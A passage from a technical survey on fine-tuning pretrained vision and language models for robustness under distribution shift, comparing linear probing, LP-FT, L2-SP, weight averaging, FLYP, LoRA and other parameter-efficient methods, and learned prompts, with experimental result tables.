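Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same result, so v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Training stops when vb₁ = 1. These two conditions give v ≈ 0.83 and b₁ ≈ 1.20, while b₂ is still 1. The model is exact for x₁, but its predictions for x₂ are 17% too low. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training rescales the features in the directions that the training data covers and leaves the others unchanged, so no single head fits both sets of directions.

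Stopping early does not help, because v rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.83 and never reaches 1. A better starting head would reduce the final error on x₂, to about 5% if v started at 0.9. In LP-FT, v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so the gradient is zero and the weights do not change.

The theorem covers linear networks with many features. At every moment of full fine-tuning, the squared error L on OOD data satisfies

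$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma}\,\Big(a\cdot\min\big(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|\big)-\epsilon\Big)$$

Here φ measures how far the starting head is from the right one, ε is the error in the pretrained features, and w⋆ contains the true weights of the whole model. The variance-like term σ measures the strength of the OOD data in its weakest direction. The constant a depends on how much the pretrained features use directions missing from the training data.

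The bound is informative only when the pretrained features are good, because a large ε makes its right side negative. The shift must also be large, meaning that the OOD data varies in directions absent from the training data. Under these conditions, as ε approaches zero, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning.

When the pretrained features are poor, full fine-tuning can instead outperform linear probing OOD. Suppose b₁ had started at 0.5 in the small model. Linear probing would set v = 2 and double every prediction for x₂, while full fine-tuning would end at v = b₁ = 1 and be right on both inputs. With a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning scored 71% OOD and linear probing 66%.

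Two other checks support the theory. When the researchers used OOD data to choose each method's settings and stopping point, linear probing still beat full fine-tuning by 67.1% to 61.3%. In the second check, on Living-17, full fine-tuning moved features by an average of 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for OOD images, compared with 0.0011 and 0.0009 for LP-FT. The difference between in-distribution and OOD images is small, so real networks do not separate covered from uncovered directions as cleanly as the small model does. The much smaller movement under LP-FT is stronger evidence that the starting head matters.

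The proof for LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) covers only perfect pretrained features, where linear probing alone already has no error. LP-FT's advantage over linear probing is an experimental result with exceptions. With a CLIP vision transformer on Living-17, LP-FT scored 86.1% out of distribution and linear probing scored 87.6%.

### Penalising distance from the starting weights

LP-FT limits the damage indirectly, through the head. A more direct approach is to keep the weights near their pretrained values θ₀. L2-SP does this with a form of weight decay that pulls them towards θ₀ instead of zero:

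$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$$

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared L2-SP with other methods on a CLIP ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer. Its version of full fine-tuning starts from a head made of CLIP's class descriptions instead of a random one. The paper's own method, FLYP, fine-tunes with the pretraining loss. The "averaged" column gives the results after mixing each fine-tuned model's weights with the original CLIP weights.

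| Method | ImageNet | Five ImageNet shifts | Five shifts, averaged | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 58.7% | 58.7% | 11.0 | 18.7% |
| Linear probing | 79.9% | 57.2% | 58.3% | 31.1 | 30.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 61.3% | 35.0 | 39.2% |
| L2-SP | 81.6% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 35.3 | 39.4% |
| LP-FT | 81.8% | 60.5% | 61.8% | 34.7 | 40.4% |
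| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% | 63.2% | 35.6 | 41.3% |

iWildCam contains wildlife photographs, and its score (macro F1) gives each species equal weight. FMoW contains satellite images. CLIP is poor at both without training, and there full fine-tuning beat linear probing out of distribution as well. Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite on FMoW, but with a network pretrained on satellite images. The two studies also define the shift differently, but the contrast fits the requirement for good features.

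L2-SP recovered 3.1 points on the ImageNet shifts and almost nothing on the other two datasets. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues obtained 80.0% out-of-distribution accuracy with this kind of penalty, compared with 77.7% for full fine-tuning and 82.6% for LP-FT.

Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, compare L2-SP with self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data instead of changes in its weights. They solve both exactly for a linear image encoder. Let w₀ be the pretrained weight along one direction of the data, w_task the weight that fits the new task, and s the strength of the training data in that direction. Their solutions then reduce to

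$$w_{\text{L2-SP}}=\frac{s\,w_{\text{task}}+\lambda w_0}{s+\lambda},\qquad w_{\text{distil}}=\frac{w_{\text{task}}+\lambda w_0}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, L2-SP keeps 20% of the old weight where s = 4 and 80% where s = 0.25. Self-distillation keeps 50% in both cases. L2-SP therefore adapts least where the training data varies least, even if the task needs a change there. Where the training data does not vary at all, both methods leave the old weight, w₀, unchanged.

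How far the weights move during fine-tuning is only a rough guide to what a model has lost. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, measured this distance for eight ways of fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and found that larger movements went with lower zero-shot accuracy (correlation −0.82). But three of the four methods that moved the weights furthest were forms of adversarial training, which can lower accuracy for other reasons.

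### Averaging the weights before and after

Instead of restraining the model during training, a developer can fine-tune it freely and go part of the way back afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this method WiSE-FT. It averages each weight of the zero-shot model θ₀ with the same weight of the fine-tuned model θ₁:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

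The result is one network, so it costs no more to run than either original. With a large CLIP model, the accuracies were:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both originals on both measures. The two originals share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network that does no better than guessing.

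It is easiest to see why averaging the weights helps when only the head changes, because the result is then the same as averaging the class scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores the right class for a sketch 3 points above a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model scores the wrong one 1 point above the right one. The average then puts the right class ahead by 1 point. Wortsman and colleagues found that zero-shot models were more confident on shifted data and models with fine-tuned heads were more confident on ImageNet, so each tended to decide the averaged prediction where it was more accurate.

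Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less important. Changing the learning rate by a factor of ten changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy under shift by as much as 8 points. A developer who sees only in-distribution data would not notice the difference under shift. Wortsman and colleagues also tried the L2-SP penalty, but no value of λ did better than the best averages. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target.

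That default depends on the zero-shot model already being useful. With their large CLIP model, α = 0.5 raised the OOD score on iWildCam by 6.2 points over full fine-tuning. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that with the smaller ViT-B/16, the same α lowered the score from 35.6 to 30.8, and even the best α gave only 33.1. Goyal and colleagues chose α by in-distribution validation, which avoided this loss on iWildCam but brought no gain.

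Averaging does not protect against deliberate attacks. In tests by Chopra and colleagues, a WiSE-FT model had 0% accuracy against attacks that changed pixels by up to 4/255.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Standard fine-tuning replaces CLIP's image-text matching with a classification loss and usually leaves the text encoder unchanged. FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", keeps the original task. It turns the label of each training image xᵢ into a description tᵢ, such as "a photo of a dog", and minimises

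$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\cos\big(I(x_i),T(t_j)\big)}{\tau}$$

over batches of B images. The first term matches each image to its description among all those in the batch, and the second matches each description to its image. Both encoders learn, and the way the model classifies images stays the same.

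In Goyal and colleagues' comparison, FLYP scored 5.4 points higher than full fine-tuning on the ImageNet shifts. It matched LP-FT on the shifts and was more accurate on ImageNet itself. When the researchers averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with the original CLIP weights, FLYP's lead over full fine-tuning fell to 1.9 points. Averaging alone added 6.5 points to full fine-tuning, so it improved accuracy on the shifts more than changing the loss did.

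Goyal and colleagues conclude that an exact match with pretraining matters, but they leave open why the pretraining loss helps. Training both encoders with a classification loss instead gave worse results, and so did freezing the text encoder. The pretraining loss also pushes an image away from the description of another image of the same class. This looks like a flaw, but removing the terms responsible lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a tumour-detection task. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines FLYP with a constraint that explicitly preserves the geometry of the pretrained image and text vectors.

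### A few labelled images per class

All these results come from training on full training sets, but many developers have only a few labelled images. In *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) repeated the comparison on CLIP ViT-B/16 with 16 ImageNet images per class. The OOD column averages the results on ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -A and -R.

| Method | ImageNet | OOD |
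|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.8% | 57.2% |
| Linear probing | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| Linear probing, averaged with zero-shot head | 72.0% | 60.7% |
| Full fine-tuning of the image encoder | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| FLYP | 74.3% | 58.2% |
| Fine-tuning the top four blocks | 74.3% | 61.2% |
| SRAPF | 76.4% | 64.4% |

Full fine-tuning was slightly better than linear probing out of distribution and slightly worse in distribution, the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' average results. This may be because Wang and colleagues used a learning rate for the head 1,000 times as high as for the rest of the network, so the head could adapt before the features changed much. FLYP did worst of the trained methods out of distribution, although it was not averaged with the original model here.

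Fine-tuning only the top of the image encoder mainly improved in-distribution accuracy. As the number of fine-tuned blocks rose from one to all 12, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.9% to 72.8%, while out-of-distribution accuracy stayed between 61.0% and 61.4%.

SRAPF, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, has two stages. The first fine-tunes the top four blocks on the labelled images plus pictures from a public web collection whose captions mention the class names. The second continues with the labelled images alone and adds small adversarial changes to their features. Most of the out-of-distribution gain comes from the extra pictures. In a one-stage test, they raised accuracy by 4.3 points on sketches and 3.5 on artistic renditions, but by less than half a point on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. The extra pictures probably included similar drawings, which made the sketches and renditions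 less unfamiliar. The adversarial changes raised out-of-distribution accuracy by only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues warn that retrieving extra pictures may fail for specialised tasks whose images differ from anything in public collections.

### Which methods hold up in 2026

With full training sets, limiting changes to the features now works about as well as averaging the weights. Morelli and colleagues tested a penalty on the squared change in each image's final feature vector. They also tested SAE-FT, which uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the vector down into a few recognisable features. SAE-FT penalises fine-tuning for activating new features in an image, but not for strengthening or weakening those already active.

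| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Four ImageNet shifts | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 35.6 | 40.2% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% | 36.6 | 40.1% |
| WiSE-FT, best α on iWildCam and FMoW | 81.7% | 64.4% | 33.1 | 42.1% |
| Penalty on feature changes | 82.8% | 64.5% | 34.7 | 42.8% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 38.1 | 42.8% |

On the ImageNet shifts, the simple feature penalty performs as well as WiSE-FT, and it scores a point higher on ImageNet itself. SAE-FT clearly leads only on iWildCam, where the original model is weak and has more room to improve. Its score there varied by 1.6 points between runs. FLYP without averaging gains little over full fine-tuning.

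Keeping more of the original features did not by itself raise accuracy. Full fine-tuning preserved 19% of the features the autoencoder had found in the original model, WiSE-FT preserved 43%, the simple penalty 67% and SAE-FT 78%. The last three methods had almost the same accuracy on the ImageNet shifts.

The full fine-tuning baseline also varies between studies by more than any of these gains. On the same four test sets and with the same CLIP architecture, it averaged 48.1% in Kumar and colleagues' experiments and 59.1% here. The random head and other training settings could both have lowered the earlier figure, so a method's lead over full fine-tuning means little unless the baseline is well tuned.

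*ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) applies weight averaging to SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model, for searching fashion products. Its developers tried ten values of α and kept the one that did best against two baselines across all their benchmarks, so those benchmarks no longer count as unseen data. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages an early and a late checkpoint of a language model, which keeps the variety of the early model's answers and the accuracy of the late one.

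Better pretrained models may make full fine-tuning unnecessary for many tasks. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, return to linear probing, but count each class name as κ extra labelled images. If n images of a class have the average feature vector x̄ and the name has the text vector t, the estimated centre of the class is

$$\hat m=\frac{n\bar x+\kappa t}{n+\kappa}$$

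For CLIP, κ is about 4, so the class name has 80% of the weight when there is one image and 20% when there are 16. The actual classifier also has a penalty that pulls its head towards the zero-shot head. This penalty applies the idea behind L2-SP to the head alone, and it weakens as the number of images grows.

On features from PE-Core, a newer image-text model the same size as CLIP ViT-B/16, this probe averaged 82.7% across 11 datasets with one image per class and 88.0% with 16. The best published results for that CLIP model were 76.1% and 86.8%. The probe reached only 71.1% and 81.4% on CLIP's own features, so the gain comes from the newer encoder. Bensaid and colleagues also ran earlier adaptation methods on features from a larger PE-Core model, and none materially improved on the probe. These are in-distribution scores, so they don't measure how the classifier behaves under shift. But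 freezing the encoder prevents feature distortion, and the case for fine-tuning it is now strongest on data like iWildCam, where the pretrained features are not good enough.

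## Adapters and low-rank updates compared with full fine-tuning

In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the developer trains a small number of added or selected parameters and keeps the rest of the pretrained model fixed. These methods became popular because they save memory, but they might also help with unseen data, since a model that changes less may keep more of its general behaviour. A rival view is that the number of trained parameters matters less than their location in the network and the learning rate.

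### Five ways to change a few parameters

Most of these methods target transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention module, which combines information from different parts of the input, and a feed-forward network, which processes each part separately.

A bottleneck adapter is a small network inserted after one of these modules. It compresses a feature vector h, applies a non-linear function σ, expands the result and adds it to the original:

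$$h'=h+W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}h)$$

With 768 features and a bottleneck of 96, the two matrices have 147,456 weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no new layers. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns and learns an update to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α sets the scale of the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while a rank-8 update (r = 8) has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288, about 2% as many.

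LoRA trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning because it restricts which updates are possible. If r = 1, B = (1, 2) and A = (3, 0, 1), the rows of the update BA are (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). With rank 1, every row of BA is a multiple of A's single row, and with rank 8, every row is a weighted sum of A's eight rows. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) explains that the developer can add BA to the original weights W₀ after training, so LoRA does not slow the finished model down, whereas adapters add computation to every prediction.

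BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, one for each output. (IA)³ learns one multiplier per feature to strengthen or weaken that feature inside the attention module and the feed-forward network. Compacter is an adapter whose matrices are built from Kronecker products, which replace each entry of one matrix with that entry times the whole of a second matrix. A 4 × 4 matrix and a 192 × 24 matrix therefore produce a 768 × 96 matrix from 4,624 numbers instead of 73,728.

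### Robustness over the course of fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compared these five methods with full fine-tuning and linear probing. They fine-tuned 231 models from the same vision transformer, ViT-Base, which had been pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images. They used five datasets to test robustness to attack and a sixth, DomainNet, to test accuracy on unseen domains. None of the models trained on attacked images. The researchers measured accuracy and robustness repeatedly during training, at first every 50 steps.

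On Caltech-256, a collection of images of everyday objects, accuracy on clean images reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to around 10% by the end of training. Every method showed this rise and fall, with the peak in the first three passes through the data. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first uses its pretrained features and later learns fragile features of the new dataset, which improve accuracy but are easy to attack.

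The attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10, so even the peak of 25% shows little robustness. The figures also come from a single 15-step PGD attack, and a stronger one might have lowered them.

To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy and robust accuracy of every saved version of a model. They kept the versions that no other version beat on both measures, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the method offers better trade-offs between accuracy and robust accuracy.

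| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

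BitFit did best on the two simpler datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Compacter did best on the three more complex ones. Li and colleagues conclude that complex tasks favour methods that change the attention layers. The table supports this only weakly, because BitFit was only 0.01 behind Compacter on each complex dataset, and adapters and LoRA, which also act on the attention layers, had the two smallest areas on Caltech-256.

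The number of trained parameters does not explain the ranking either. BitFit trains very few parameters and did better than full fine-tuning on every dataset, but linear probing, which leaves the whole pretrained network unchanged, was last or close to last on most of them.

Li and colleagues also argue from theory that full fine-tuning should be more fragile, using the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed with one robust feature and many weak ones. Their derivation is flawed. Fine-tuning in their model doubles the weights it changes, so full fine-tuning doubles all the weights on the weak features. This leaves every prediction the same, so it cannot make the classifier more fragile.

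### Accuracy on unseen domains

On DomainNet, each model was trained on one of six domains, such as photographs, clip art or quick drawings, and tested on the others. Accuracy on the unseen domains rose early and then levelled off below accuracy on the training domain, and both fell slightly late in training. There was no trade-off between the two like the one between accuracy and robustness to attack, so a developer worried only about a change of style would have little reason to stop training when robustness to attack peaks early on.

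The parameter-efficient methods did about equally well on unseen domains. Full fine-tuning had the highest average, 73%, and linear probing the lowest, 61%. These averages use each model's best score on the unseen domains during training, which a developer could not identify without data from those domains. Even so, they provide no evidence that changing fewer parameters improves accuracy under shift.

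Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on DomainNet, where linear probing did much better than full fine-tuning. Their models started from CLIP, whose web data probably included many drawings, while ImageNet consists mainly of photographs. Freezing a network preserves only what it has already learned, so the better method may depend on the pretrained model. Li and colleagues tested only one pretrained model and one dataset for distribution shift, so their results don't settle the question.

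*LARGO* (2025) notes that parameter-efficient methods often overlook distribution shift. It cites earlier work in which updating only selected layers improved out-of-distribution performance, so which layers are updated may matter more than how many.

### What LoRA learns and forgets

Language models provide more direct evidence on whether small updates preserve general abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) of raw text, and others used questions with answers. The researchers measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science, on which the original model already did fairly well.

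The table shows the best score on the target task and a score on the general tests, which sometimes comes from a different point in training. The LoRA results use rank 256, except for the 50.9%, which uses rank 64.

| Training data | Target task, full | Target task, LoRA | General tests, full | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Maths, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
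| Code, questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Maths, questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA kept much more general ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly more after training on mathematics. It also learned less when trained on raw text. On code questions, LoRA with rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the target task and still forgot less, but the more common rank of 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues judged full fine-tuning to offer the better compromise between learning and forgetting for mathematics.

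LoRA also reduced forgetting more than two ordinary regularisers did. In the code experiment, the model forgot about as much with weight decay or dropout in the attention layers as with full fine-tuning.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods reach the same accuracy on the new task. But with some choices of α and learning rate, LoRA forgot more, although its accuracy on the new task was nearly the same.

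"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" traces much of the forgetting in LoRA-tuned models to "intruder dimensions". Any weight matrix can be split into directions, called singular vectors, ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. Weakening these new directions after training restored much of the model's fit to its pretraining data and barely lowered its accuracy on the new task.

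A penalty can also reduce forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA lost a substantial part of its performance on the original domain, and penalising changes that matter to that domain recovered about 4 percentage points.

### Learning rate and placement

Biderman and colleagues and the AI company Thinking Machines both found that the best learning rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. Comparing the two methods at the same rate therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often make this mistake when they switch to LoRA.

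Many differences between methods shrink when learning rates are well chosen. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), the LoRA variants tested on a small language model all peaked at about 37% on common-sense questions, although one needed a learning rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trains only one vector per layer, which the model adds to its internal features for every input. Across 18 models, average accuracy was 74.6% with this method, 74.5% with rank-8 LoRA, and 62.0% without training. The best learning rate for the single vector varied by a factor of 1,000 between models and tasks, so the rate needs careful tuning.

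The choice of which layers to update affects performance even when the number of trainable parameters is nearly the same. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, rank-128 updates to the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B (0.24 billion parameters) did better than rank-256 updates to the attention layers (0.25 billion). Adding attention updates to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further. These tests measured how well the models learned the new data, so they do not show which placement is best when the data distribution shifts.

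### A controlled comparison on safe and unsafe prompts

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested how much the learning rate affects the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained models with 400 million parameters to classify chatbot requests as safe or unsafe. LoRA trained about 8 million parameters and full fine-tuning trained 396 million. Most versions were run with 15 random seeds, but the two that also generated a reason for each answer were run with nine. The researchers decided in advance to call the methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within ±2 percentage points.

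The main test used an encoder, a model that reads the whole request and outputs a class. At learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The interval for the difference ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points, so the result was inconclusive. Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data. For both methods, the best rate was a quarter of the original. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at the original rate than at the best one, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. When they repeated the main test with the new rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, and the methods were equivalent.

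That result covers only requests from the same source as the training data. The researchers tested on unfamiliar requests only at the original rates. WildJailbreak contains artificial requests, many written to disguise harmful intent. ToxicChat contains real user messages, and OR-Bench includes harmless requests that look harmful. The decoders in the table generate their answer as text, and some add a one-sentence reason after the verdict. All figures except those for OR-Bench are balanced accuracies.

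| Model | Training | Familiar requests | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder | Full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, verdict | LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| Decoder, verdict | Full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% |
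| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, verdict | None | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

The fully fine-tuned encoder did better than LoRA on unfamiliar requests in all three datasets, but part of that lead may come from LoRA's poorly chosen learning rate. The OR-Bench figures also varied widely between seeds.

Training the decoder to add a reason after its verdict had a larger effect. It raised the WildJailbreak score by 13 points with LoRA and 11 with full fine-tuning, even though the reason came too late to influence the verdict. On familiar requests, adding a reason raised the LoRA decoder's score by 4 points, while adding a fixed sentence of the same length did not help. Some of that gain may be due to the learning rate, because the LoRA decoder without reasons scored 1.7 points higher when retrained at half the original rate.

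The untrained model did much better than all the trained ones on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, which shows that a model can score well on familiar requests and still have serious weaknesses. The untrained model is about twenty times larger and comes from a different family, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning caused the small models' errors.

### Rank, noisy labels and sparse updates

A small update can protect a model from errors in its training data. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) fine-tuned a small vision transformer, DeiT-Tiny, on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, a fifth of them mislabelled. Ma trained the same attention matrices either through LoRA or directly, and tested on correctly labelled images.

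| Update | Weights trained, relative to direct training | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.7% | 1.571 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 44% | 2.102 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 89% | 2.089 |
| LoRA, rank 192 | 133% | 2.069 |
| LoRA, rank 768 | 533% | 1.953 |
| Direct training | 100% | 1.979 |

Rank 1 had by far the lowest loss. The loss rose steeply once the rank was high enough for the model to fit the wrong labels. Rank 1 also beat direct training on two of the three other vision models, but not on a language model with 7 billion parameters.

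At rank 192, LoRA can represent every update that direct training can, yet its loss was still higher. Ma then fixed the matrix A so that its rows were perpendicular and of equal length, and trained only B. This removed nearly all of the difference in loss, so the way an update is parameterised can matter even when it doesn't limit which updates are possible.

In *Beyond LoRA*, Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce LoRA's training time and memory use with a sparse version that changes only the first r columns of each weight matrix. They compared 11 methods on 10 pretrained models and found that none was best overall. With ViT-Base on Office-Home, the sparse version scored 89.2%, ordinary LoRA 89.0% and full fine-tuning 86.4%. The order reversed with the language model TinyLlama on a test of logical reasoning, where full fine-tuning scored 47.5%, ordinary LoRA 41.5% and the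 sparse version 39.1%. The sparse versions cut training time by 5% to 10% and peak memory by 5% to 15%.

Cadenhead and colleagues also measured generalisation, using the gap between training and test loss. Both sets of data came from the same source, so this gap is weak evidence of how a model handles distribution shift. Intruder dimensions did not reliably predict the gap. In their vision experiments, full fine-tuning produced some of the highest numbers of intruder dimensions, the opposite of what Shuttleworth and colleagues had found in language models.

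The amount of training data also affects which method is best. *Medical Image Segmentation* cites an experiment on skin-lesion images in which LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning once the training set was cut to about 80% of its full size, while BitFit was best only below 20%. Careful tuning can make the choice of rank matter less. When Ma used correctly labelled validation images to choose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time, the difference in loss between the best and worst ranks fell from 0.53 to 0.16.

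## Learned prompts for image-text models

Prompt tuning leaves every weight of the pretrained model unchanged and trains only a few vectors in its input. CLIP suits this approach because it classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, and the wording of that text affects accuracy. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 points on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. Their method, Context Optimization (CoOp), learns the context around the class name through training instead of trial and error.

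### Replacing words with vectors

CLIP's text encoder turns each word into a vector of 512 numbers before processing it. In "a photo of a dog", four vectors represent the context and one represents the class name. CoOp keeps the vector for the name, c_k, and replaces the context with M trainable vectors that all classes share:

$$t_k=(v_1,\dots,v_M,c_k),\qquad p(k\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\cos(I(x),T(t_k))/\tau\big)$$

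The probability of each class is proportional (∝) to the same expression as with hand-written prompts. Each training step works as follows:

1. Combine the current context vectors with every class name and run the results through the text encoder T.
2. Compare the outputs with the features I(x) of a labelled image, and compute the loss on the correct class.
3. Send the gradient back through the text encoder and update only v₁ to v_M.

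Both encoders, the class names and τ stay fixed. With M = 4, training adjusts only 2,048 numbers. With 16 labelled images per class and M = 16, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average across 11 datasets. The gain was over 45 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and 4.8 points on ImageNet.

The learned vectors do not have to correspond to words. For a dataset of pets, the words nearest to the vectors included "fluffy" and "paw", but the list as a whole made no sense. According to *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026), most newer methods also produce vectors that people cannot interpret directly.

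### New images of familiar classes

To test CoOp under distribution shift, Zhou and colleagues tuned prompts on 16 images from each ImageNet class and applied them unchanged to four shifted versions of ImageNet. These results are for CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 66.7% | 60.8% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 74.0% | 57.2% |
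| Linear probing | 65.9% | 56.3% | 34.8% | 35.7% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| CoOp, 16 vectors | 71.9% | 64.2% | 46.7% | 48.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
| CoOp, 4 vectors | 71.7% | 64.6% | 47.9% | 49.9% | 75.1% | 59.4% |

CoOp beat the hand-written prompt on every test set, although its average gain under shift (2.2 points with four vectors) was less than half its gain on ImageNet. Using fewer vectors slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet but raised the average under shift, probably because it left less room to overfit. When the image encoder was the smaller ResNet-50, learned prompts with 16 vectors did slightly worse than the hand-written prompt on sketches and artistic renditions.

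Both baselines in the table are weak. The hand-written prompt is a single phrase, and averaging over several phrases raises CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 68.7%. The linear probe could also have done much better. In Wang, Liu and Kong's few-shot comparison, a linear probe on the same CLIP model, with the same number of images per class, averaged 60.3% on the same four shifts, slightly higher than CoOp.

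### New classes

In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), the same researchers tested whether a learned prompt also works for classes it was not tuned on. They split the classes of each of the 11 datasets in half, tuned the prompt on the "base" half, and tested it on each half separately, with the model choosing only among that half's classes. They called their improved method CoCoOp.

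| Classes tested | Hand-written prompt | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes, average of 11 datasets | 69.3% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| New classes, average of 11 datasets | 74.2% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| New classes, ImageNet | 68.1% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| New classes, flowers | 77.8% | 59.7% | 71.8% |
| New classes, aircraft | 36.3% | 22.3% | 23.7% |
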